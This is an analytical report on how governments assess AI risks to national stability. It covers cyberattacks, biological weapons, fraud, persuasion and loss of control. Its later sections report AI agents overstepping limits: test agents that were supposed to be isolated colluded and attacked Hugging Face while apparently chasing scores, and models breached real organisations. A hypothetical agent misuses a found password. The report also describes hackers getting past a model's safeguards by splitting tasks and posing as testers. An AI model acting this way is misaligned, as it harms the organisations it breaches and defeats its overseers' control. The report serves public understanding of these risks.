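China's internet regulator oversees a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes it as non-binding guidance for developers and users. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces how the framework's treatment of loss of control developed. In the 2024 version, the committee wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to risks to human survival.

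The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September 2026, the day after Chen's article. In the preface, the committee wrote that AI was already showing signs of self-acceleration, as models learn to optimise and improve themselves. It called for attention and vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this progress might exceed human foresight and control. This is close to what Andy Burnham told British MPs about recursive self-improvement eleven weeks later, though the committee's language was calmer. The committee gave no probability or date either.

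The framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and secondary effects on society. The committee paid particular attention to agents because AI was moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and online failures could spread to the physical world. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, organisations should, under the framework, give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, and have a person approve high-risk actions.

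The same commentary says the framework covers many risks that American proposals do not, including threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. It also reports that the committee listed supply chains cut by foreign export controls as an inherent risk of AI. If so, the committee listed a political dispute with Washington alongside technical faults. The committee called innovation and development the "first priority", but it also called the prevention of risk the starting point and goal of its work.

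China's national emergency plan, which the leadership revised in early 2025, covers natural disasters and epidemics and also requires authorities to monitor AI security. Unlike the British risk register, it assigns duties and does not score each danger for likelihood and impact.

Chinese officials described the risks of AI more specifically during 2026. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that in May three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. In July Xi told an AI conference that AI should "always remain under human control". On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

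Chinese officials share some of the American researchers' fears but distrust the American companies' remedy. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that state media attacked the calls for a slower pace as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering". A day later he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The two remarks are compatible if he believed governments could manage the danger without letting American firms set the terms. CNA also reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight.

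### Systemic risk in EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most precise legal definition in any of these texts. A "systemic risk" has to meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
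3. The harm can spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on the models.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Joe Biden's 2023 order. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model can be good at one harmful task. The European Commission can therefore also designate models below the law's threshold.

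The definition leaves out some ways AI could disrupt a country. If most European hospitals used the same simple program to schedule operations and it failed, the result could be a national emergency. But it would not be a systemic risk under the Act, because it did not come from the capabilities of an advanced general-purpose model. Other parts of the Act, or other laws, would have to deal with it.

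The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that developers who sign must always assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm,** including help for people who want to build such weapons.
- **Loss of control,** in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
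- **Cyber offence,** meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation,** which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The entry on manipulation overlaps with Chen's warning about rumours, but Chen was concerned about their possible effect on the state, while the EU is concerned about people's ability to make free choices, whoever is trying to influence them.

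The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act does not apply to a system that a French intelligence agency uses only to track foreign spies, but it would apply if the police used the same system to investigate burglaries. The exemption does not stop the EU from regulating AI that could endanger a country. For example, a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe still has to consider whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

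AI has a smaller role in the Commission's security strategies. The Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 takes an "all-hazards" approach, planning for the consequences of a crisis whatever its cause. ProtectEU, the internal security strategy published days later, deals with organised crime, terrorism and hostile states, and describes AI as a tool for both criminals and the police. Europol, the EU's police agency, had warned in March that AI was making organised crime easier to expand and harder to detect.

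### Canada, India and South Korea

Canadian officials have been more willing to state how likely a harm is. In a March 2025 assessment of threats to the coming general election, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it expected hostile actors to use AI. But it judged it "very unlikely" that disinformation or AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine the integrity of Canada's democratic processes in that election. Chen described a similar danger without estimating its likelihood. The Canadian judgement covered only one election, so it does not show whether years of false material would wear down public trust.

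India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 place more weight on harm to particular groups. The risks they list include malicious use, discrimination, loss of control and threats to national security. The guidelines call for risk assessment based on evidence of harm in India, with attention to vulnerable people such as children and women targeted with deepfakes. They also say that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over cautious restraint. The government hopes AI will improve public services, so in its view delay can also harm people.

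South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, regulates AI mainly by where it is used. It concentrates on ten "high-impact" fields, including energy, health care, nuclear power, hiring and lending, according to a commentary in OhmyNews. The commentary argues that this approach will struggle with AI agents, which can move from one field to another during a task. This objection is persuasive for agents with broad access to the internet, but it matters less for a system that stays in one hospital or bank, where an existing regulator knows what a dangerous failure looks like.

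### Joint statements

The broadest early agreement was the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including Britain, the United States, China and India, signed it. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation and the problem of keeping AI in line with human intent.

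The signatories could agree partly because the declaration was so general. It did not rank the dangers, give probabilities or oblige any country to stop a dangerous project. China signed a similar declaration at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

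On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council heard a starker warning from outside government, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Amodei told its members that AI could be a risk to all, according to the Associated Press. Because the council's job is to maintain international peace and security, holding the briefing there presented AI as more than a matter of product safety. But the briefing shows what two American companies wanted governments to hear, and it did not commit any council member to their view.

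Put side by side, the national documents agree most on cyberattacks and least on the dangers that arise from rivalry between states.

| Danger | Who names it | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on essential services | All the major powers | Chen singled out American models; Gabbard cited an extortion campaign |
| AI systems outside human control | China, the EU, India, Britain and the US intelligence agencies | President Trump dismisses the fear, and Chen's six risks do not include it |
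| Biological and chemical weapons | Britain, the EU and the United States, with China joining them at Bletchley | Absent from Chen's six risks |
| Disinformation and manipulation | China, the EU, Britain and Canada | China sees a threat to the political system; the 2026 American assessment barely touches the subject |
| Falling behind in AI | The United States, Britain and China | Outside the EU's definition of systemic risk |
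| Foreign technology controls | China | The United States regards its controls as protection |

Governments that name the same danger may still want to control different things. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to CNA. Antena 3 reports that before Xi met Trump in September 2026, Chinese officials had raised AI safety with their American counterparts and warned them against banning Chinese open-source models. Beijing was therefore discussing access to markets and technology as well as safety.

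At the summit, the two governments agreed to keep talking. On 25 September the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It said both sides had accepted that name. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American name suggests a focus on future systems more capable than people, while the Chinese name is broad enough to cover everything on Chen's list, including export controls. The incident channel could still be useful without agreement on the name, provided that each government tells the other when an AI system has crossed into its networks.

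## How could misuse of AI disrupt a country?

Misuse means a person, group or state deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. It is the most familiar of the four mechanisms in official documents, because police forces and intelligence agencies have always dealt with people who intend harm. Officials write mostly about cyberattacks, but also about biological and chemical weapons, fraud and political manipulation. Researchers have measured AI's hacking ability, and investigators have documented attacks that used AI, but nobody has yet shown that AI caused a serious national disruption. A large biological attack would clearly disrupt a country, but it is uncertain whether AI brings anyone closer to carrying one out. Researchers have shown in experiments that AI can change individual people's minds, but unsettling a society would take much more.

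### Cheaper and faster cyberattacks

An attacker usually has to find a target, break into its network, gain wider access there, and then steal or lock something valuable. People with scarce skills used to do much of this by hand. AI can write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, search unfamiliar code for flaws, and use the result of a failed attempt to plan the next one.

The main British assessment of these changes is *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025 by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that helps protect British networks. The NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI at several stages of an attack. It expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new kinds of attack.

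Lower costs make more targets worth attacking. Suppose a gang has a 1% chance of extorting £50,000 from a small firm. The attempt is worth £500 on average, so spending £1,000 of a skilled hacker's time on it would lose money. If software cuts the cost to £10, the gang can profitably attack that firm and thousands like it, including small suppliers to hospitals and power companies.

When a software company publishes a fix for a flaw, it also alerts attackers to the flaw. They then race to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, before organisations update their systems. The NCSC wrote that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further.

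Suppose a hospital installs each fix 30 days after its release. If the time attackers need to write an exploit falls from 25 days to two, the hospital's exposure grows from five days to 28. Power stations and factories often take longer to update because engineers cannot easily stop the machinery, and the NCSC expected the threat to such equipment to grow where its security was poor.

AI also lowers the skill an attacker needs, although the NCSC expected the most advanced uses to stay with well-funded states in the near term. It predicted that skilled criminals would package AI tools and sell them as a service, which would improve novices' abilities "from a low base". Organisations can also make themselves more vulnerable by connecting AI systems to their networks. An attacker can hide instructions in text that an AI system reads, and may be able to use that system to reach other systems.

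Between September and November 2026, the NCSC saw a marked rise in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. These frameworks let AI models operate ordinary hacking tools, examine the results and adapt. Some of the attacks took services down. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that several of the frameworks began as legitimate products for testing a company's defences. The security firm Infrawatch found them running on 8,105 machines, though some of those may belong to legitimate testers.

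The frameworks mostly searched for leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. They gave attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked, according to the NCSC, but they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. That may be enough to cause trouble in a country with many neglected systems.

### What the security agencies forecast

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has predicted more damage from AI since January 2024, when it forecast that the volume and impact of cyber attacks would rise over the next two years. Its May 2025 assessment covered the period to 2027. On 3 November 2026, the agency added a warning about critical national infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

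British intelligence analysts assign a probability range to each term they use for likelihood, so their forecasts are more precise than they first appear. The last column of the table shows the range for each forecast.

| Date of forecast | What the NCSC expected | Term used | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | Almost certain | 95% or more |
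| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| November 2026 | AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |

"Unlikely" here still means a chance of roughly one in three or one in four, and most people would take that high a risk of a house fire seriously. The analysts also warned in 2025 that "technical surprise is likely".

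The infrastructure forecast of November 2026 is the most probable of the later forecasts, but a single attack would fulfil it. It would come true if a criminal gang used AI-powered malware against one hospital, airport or power station, even if the hospital restored its records within hours. The NCSC therefore gave a high probability to such an attack but did not estimate the probability of national disruption.

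The Five Eyes cyber security agencies used their most urgent language in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement to company boards and other leaders dated 22 June. The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The heads of the agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and they wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

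In context, the timeline in that sentence refers to what the models will be able to do and is not a prediction of blackouts within months. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies gave no probability for any attack and published no test results with the statement. Their recommendations, which they acknowledged were not new, were to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install fixes faster, replace unsupported software, control who has access and rehearse for a breach.

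The statement is still useful evidence of what American officials believed. Leaders from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency signed it three months after the Annual Threat Assessment, where the intelligence agencies wrote only that AI could affect cyber attack and defence.

### What the AI Security Institute measured

The best public support for these warnings comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models on hacking exercises before and after release. One exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting the network to taking it over. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference between those two scores,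 but completing the attack at all was a real change from earlier models.

If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed one may alert the victim. The institute's simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows what AI can do to a weakly defended network, but it is weaker evidence of what AI can do to a well-defended one.

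The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. At the end of 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, and by the following year it had lowered its estimate to the five months that Narayan reported to Parliament. In a year, a limit of one hour would grow to just under three hours at the slower rate and to more than five at the faster rate.

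These tests give strong evidence that advances in AI can produce the capability needed to disrupt a country, which is the first step towards disruption. Attackers have also used automated frameworks against real organisations. This supports the next step, that the capability gives attackers an opening, at least against organisations with poor security.

### Are serious attacks becoming more common?

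The NCSC's case numbers show no clear rise, though they might if AI were already doing great damage. The agency dealt with 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the year to August 2025, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 80 for the year to August 2026.

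The NCSC's figures show serious incidents falling by about 60% in a year when AI's hacking ability was growing quickly, but the NCSC may have changed how it counts them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm'* reported that its chief executive, Richard Horne, had called the number of incidents "fairly steady" in April 2026, which is hard to reconcile with such a fall. The figures don't show whether the 2024 forecast was right, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without AI.

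Information about the attackers is a little better. Horne said in a lecture that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the firms that support it, and that it believed around 75% had links to states. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* gives the period as the year to May 2026, while Computer Weekly gives it as January to May, which would mean a much higher rate. Russia, China and Iran had skilled hackers long before they had capable AI, so AI affects how often they attack more than whether they can.

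Attackers also use familiar methods to get in. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began with flaws in public-facing software, deceptive messages, stolen accounts, or services that let staff connect remotely. Horne blamed organisations that bought "tech on the cheap" and kept running it after its makers had stopped supporting it. In his account, AI increases the harm from ignoring this old problem.

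### Three attacks that used AI

The most detailed evidence of AI's role in cyberattacks comes from two cases Anthropic reported, because the attackers used its product and left records of what they asked it to do.

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The victims included health care providers, emergency services and government bodies, and Gabbard later described the campaign to the Senate. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, helped choose which files to take and drafted ransom notes tailored to each victim's finances.

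One person could therefore do work that might otherwise have needed a team. However, the criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking it. Leaked records can do lasting harm to patients, but they don't necessarily stop a hospital from treating them, and Anthropic did not report that any emergency service stopped working.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was more sophisticated. The company said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers got round the model's safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in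 at perhaps four to six important points in each operation.

The model also sometimes made mistakes, such as listing passwords that did not work or labelling public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. This fits the NCSC's judgement six months earlier that skilled people would remain involved in advanced attacks. Outside experts could not confirm Anthropic's percentage, because the company did not publish the technical traces that other defenders would use to recognise the same intruder. The campaign's purpose was spying. A spy who can read a chemical company's files may also be able to damage its systems, but there is no public evidence that anyone tried to do so in this campaign.

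The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) came closest to interrupting an essential service. Staff detected it on the evening of 26 November 2026 and took several services offline as a precaution. Two days later the department confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain access to its systems (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). People could not use the websites for Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit), state pensions or disability payments. The department added 600 staff to its helplines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*.

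The attack disrupted services used by millions of people, but regular payments continued throughout. London Loves Business' *DWP restores Universal Credit platform after cyber attack* reports that about 8.4 million people were receiving Universal Credit in August and that the department pays out roughly £1.3 billion a day. The DWP announced on 2 December that the Universal Credit website was back and that it had found no evidence of lost customer data, though its investigation was still open. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reported that those two services returned about a week after the attack. If payments had also stopped for that week, people would have missed about £9 billion, and because many of them have no savings, the country would have faced an emergency.

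AI's contribution is much less clear. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, compared the official statements. Andy Burnham first told MPs that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI tools, then said later in the same answer that the government was "confirming" their use. Downing Street said that day only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI.

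Nobody in government explained whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the intrusion itself. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because attackers have used ordinary software to automate their work for decades. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) notes that the public also did not know how the attackers got in or which agency had judged that they used AI. The skills minister, Jacqui Smith, would not rule out the involvement of a hostile state, according to LBC's *Government minister refuses to rule out state involvement in DWP cyberattack*.

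Officials may have better evidence that they cannot publish during an investigation. The evidence they have released shows that the attack and the interruption happened, and that the attackers probably used AI. It doesn't show how much the AI mattered, and a capable human team might have caused the same precautionary shutdown without it.

### Defenders have AI too

The main objection to the official warnings is that AI also helps the people protecting a network. A software company can use a model to find flaws in its code and fix them before release, and each fix protects every customer who installs it. Defenders also have their own code and records, which an outsider has to steal. Anthropic used this reasoning in April 2026 when it gave selected companies early access to its Mythos Preview model to find and repair flaws. If defenders use such tools well, software could eventually become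 much harder to attack than it was before AI.

The NCSC accepts much of this argument and expects AI to become the best defence against automated attacks, but it is less confident about how long that will take. In 2025 it saw only a remote chance, at most 5%, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It expected a "digital divide" between organisations that kept up and a large number that did not.

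The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave" in which AI discovers flaws faster than most organisations can fix them, according to The Record. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* makes the related point that an organisation benefits from AI's discoveries only if it has the staff and procedures to act on them. A small water company with one engineer, for example, may be unable to fix a long list of flaws quickly.

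Defenders face a further disadvantage because they must keep services running. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's computer, but an agent that changes a hospital's network might shut down a ward. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technical director, called this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He suggested that organisations start by automating the safest tasks, such as advising a human, and that researchers find ways to prove other tasks safe.

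The danger may be greatest while attackers have adopted AI and many defenders have not. This advantage may be temporary, and governments can influence how long it lasts. Many of the weaknesses exploited in recent attacks have known fixes that do not involve AI.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Governments worry more about a single very destructive biological or chemical attack than about many small ones. COVID-19 showed how an outbreak can close schools, overwhelm hospitals and stop international travel. Even a small attack can have wide effects. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and closed a Senate office building for about three months.

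The first step, in which AI helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, is much harder to establish. Besides information, an attacker needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to avoid detection. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s. It killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American government laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Both cases involved people with expertise that most would-be attackers lack, and it is unclear whether AI can supply enough of it.

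AI models' knowledge of virology is a reason for concern. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asked models and expert virologists difficult questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while the experts averaged about 22% on questions in their own areas. But getting an experiment to work is harder than answering a question about why it failed, because it also takes practice and patience.

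In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks stood in for some of the skills that a weapon-maker might need. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, too few successes for the trial to have detected a modest benefit. The novices with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (AI made things worse) to 2.62 times (AI helped a great deal). The trial is good evidence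 that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

AI developers have made more cautious decisions. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology and released it with the matching safeguards, according to the model's February 2026 system card. When OpenAI first applied this threshold to an earlier model, in July 2025, it said it was acting as a precaution and lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way.

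In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's statement does not contradict Hong and colleagues. A well-resourced group already has a laboratory and trained staff, so better advice might save it months, while a novice with the same advice may still be unable to do the work. OpenAI's threshold is closer to what the trial measured, and the disagreement between them is partly about the burden of proof. OpenAI adds safeguards if it cannot rule out a serious danger, whereas a trial is designed to detect a benefit if one exists.

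The trial is also limited as evidence of current risk because the novices used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released several more capable generations. Newer models may be better at spotting a beginner's mistake or explaining the next step, but they may make little difference if the main obstacle is manual skill or access to materials. As of October 2026, nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial of that year's models, so governments were relying on developers' tests and judgements for the most recent systems.

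Those judgements deserve attention because developers can test a model without the safeguards that the public encounters. But a developer may also have commercial reasons to overstate the danger, so that its model seems powerful, or to understate it, so that it can release the model without further restrictions. A threshold decision also doesn't show that anyone has used a model to make a weapon. British, American and European officials warn of the danger in the documents described earlier, but cite no biological or chemical attack in which AI played a part. For now, the case for precaution depends on how bad such an attack would be and on the possibility that AI will remove an obstacle that stopped earlier groups.

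### Fraud and public confidence

Criminals have used AI for fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated imitations of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. In such a case the AI capability, the opportunity to use it and the fraud itself are all well documented, and AI mattered because the victim trusted faces and voices he recognised.

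However, it takes a great deal of fraud to disrupt a country. UK Finance, which represents British banks, reported in its *Annual Fraud Report 2025* that criminals stole £1.17 billion in 2024, about the same as the year before, although the number of cases rose by 12%. The report covers all kinds of fraud and does not isolate AI's contribution. Fraud can devastate a victim, but at this level it is a chronic problem for the country that banks and police can manage, though not very well.

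The disruption would be more serious if banks could no longer tell a customer from an imitation. They might then delay every large payment, which would slow house purchases and company payrolls. Officials have not shown how close Britain or any other country is to that point. Banks can adapt by checking payments through a separate channel, so a rise in convincing imitations would not necessarily cause a collapse in confidence.

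### From persuading a person to disrupting a society

Researchers have more thoroughly tested AI's ability to persuade people than its effect on elections. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is particularly useful because it shows that AI changed what people did, while many persuasion studies record only what people say they believe.

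*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that cared only about winning would have little reason to avoid these techniques.

But people in an experiment have agreed to take part in a conversation, whereas a hostile government has to get voters' attention first. Voters may ignore it or hear a reply from the other side soon after, and their opinions can change back before polling day. If a campaign persuaded a million people to talk to its chatbot and changed the votes of 1% of them, it would change 10,000 votes. That is too few to change the result of most national elections, but it could decide a very close one, such as the American presidential election of 2000, which came down to 537 votes in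 Florida.

A secret influence campaign could change an election result without causing visible disorder. A country might be disrupted only if officials lost the ability to run a vote, or if so many people rejected the result that public order or the authority of the state suffered. A clumsy influence campaign could cause disorder when officials discover it.

In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign in favour of Călin Georgescu, the unexpected winner. The annulment seriously disrupted national politics, but the authorities did not establish that AI had been decisive or how many votes the campaign had changed. As with the DWP's websites, the most visible disruption came from an institution trying to protect itself.

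AI could make political influence campaigns cheaper and tailor them to individual voters, which worries Chen Yixin in China and many European officials. Bengio and colleagues found documented cases of AI-enabled manipulation but judged that it was not yet widespread. Their finding is consistent with a 2025 Canadian assessment that AI-enabled activity was very unlikely to fundamentally undermine that year's election. The persuasion experiments of 2026 showed that AI was more persuasive than many officials had assumed, which is a good reason to revisit these judgements. The experiments do not show how many voters a real campaign would reach, or how a country's courts, parties and newspapers would respond.

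## Can an AI system be the danger without a hostile user?

Cyberattacks, fraud and weapons attacks normally involve someone who wants to do harm. In 2026, however, several AI agents broke into real organisations although the people running them had neither asked for nor wanted this. Governments had mentioned this possibility since 2023, usually as a remote risk, and wrote about it more urgently once incidents had occurred. There is now good evidence that agents sometimes overstep their tasks, but much weaker evidence for the larger fear of a lasting loss of control.

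### How unintended harm entered official documents

In October 2023, the UK government published a paper with five scenarios for AI in 2030. In it, officials found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could threaten human existence through misuse, poor control or misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. They added that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely, because a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and stop people from switching it off.

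A few days later, ministers gave the new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) a remit covering risks from biased software to "the most unlikely but extreme risk". The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the example of humanity losing control of AI completely. An interim scientific review that the UK government published in 2024 categorised malfunctions separately from malicious use and noted that experts disagreed about loss of control.

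In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, a warning he attributed to that year's international safety report. That October the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, included AI systems that might evade human control in his annual update on threats. The House of Lords Library quotes him as saying that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and was describing potential future risks.

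All these statements rested on reasoning about future systems, because there was little evidence from existing ones. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute called loss of control a "hypothetical but potentially catastrophic scenario", but found that some of the capabilities a model would need for it were improving. When the UK government announced the report, it said no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By the following summer, at least one AI model had shown such behaviour.

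### Overstepping, spreading and lasting loss of control

The phrase "acting on its own" covers AI situations that differ greatly in scale, though officials often discuss them as a single danger.

The mildest case is an agent that oversteps its task. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to clear a backlog of bookings. The agent lacks permission to edit some of the records, comes across a doctor's password in a shared folder and uses it. Nobody at the clinic wanted this, but it helped the agent finish the job. Developers train agents largely by rewarding them for completing tasks, and no instruction can list everything an agent must not do. A more capable and persistent agent will find more methods that its owner would have forbidden.

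Harm can also spread beyond where it began, even without advanced AI. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he expected and slowed or crashed thousands of machines, a large share of the internet at the time. AI agents could cause a similar problem if one passed a harmful plan or faulty code to others before anyone noticed.

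In a lasting loss of control, people know something is wrong and try to stop the AI system, but fail. To keep running after its operators tried to shut it down, the system would need computers they did not control, and it would have to keep defeating attempts to remove it. An agent that misuses a password shows none of these abilities. Even a thousand such agents would not amount to a lasting loss of control if their operators could switch them all off.

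### The incidents of 2026

Investigators know most about the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach four days earlier. In *AISN #79*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported that the agents had been communicating and working together before the attack.

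In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. If so, the agents were pursuing a high score and harmed a real company because it seemed useful for that purpose. This was overstepping on a large scale, and it spread among the agents, since most of them joined an attack that none had been told to carry out. OpenAI contained the agents once it knew what they were doing, so this was not a lasting loss of control.

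In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in a case that Anthony Albanese described to the UN. Medicare covers nearly everyone in Australia, so the incident bears more directly on public safety than a breach at a technology company. But it is better evidence that an AI agent can get into a public system than that it can disrupt the service behind it.

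Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that it had configured wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April. One of the models released harmful software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

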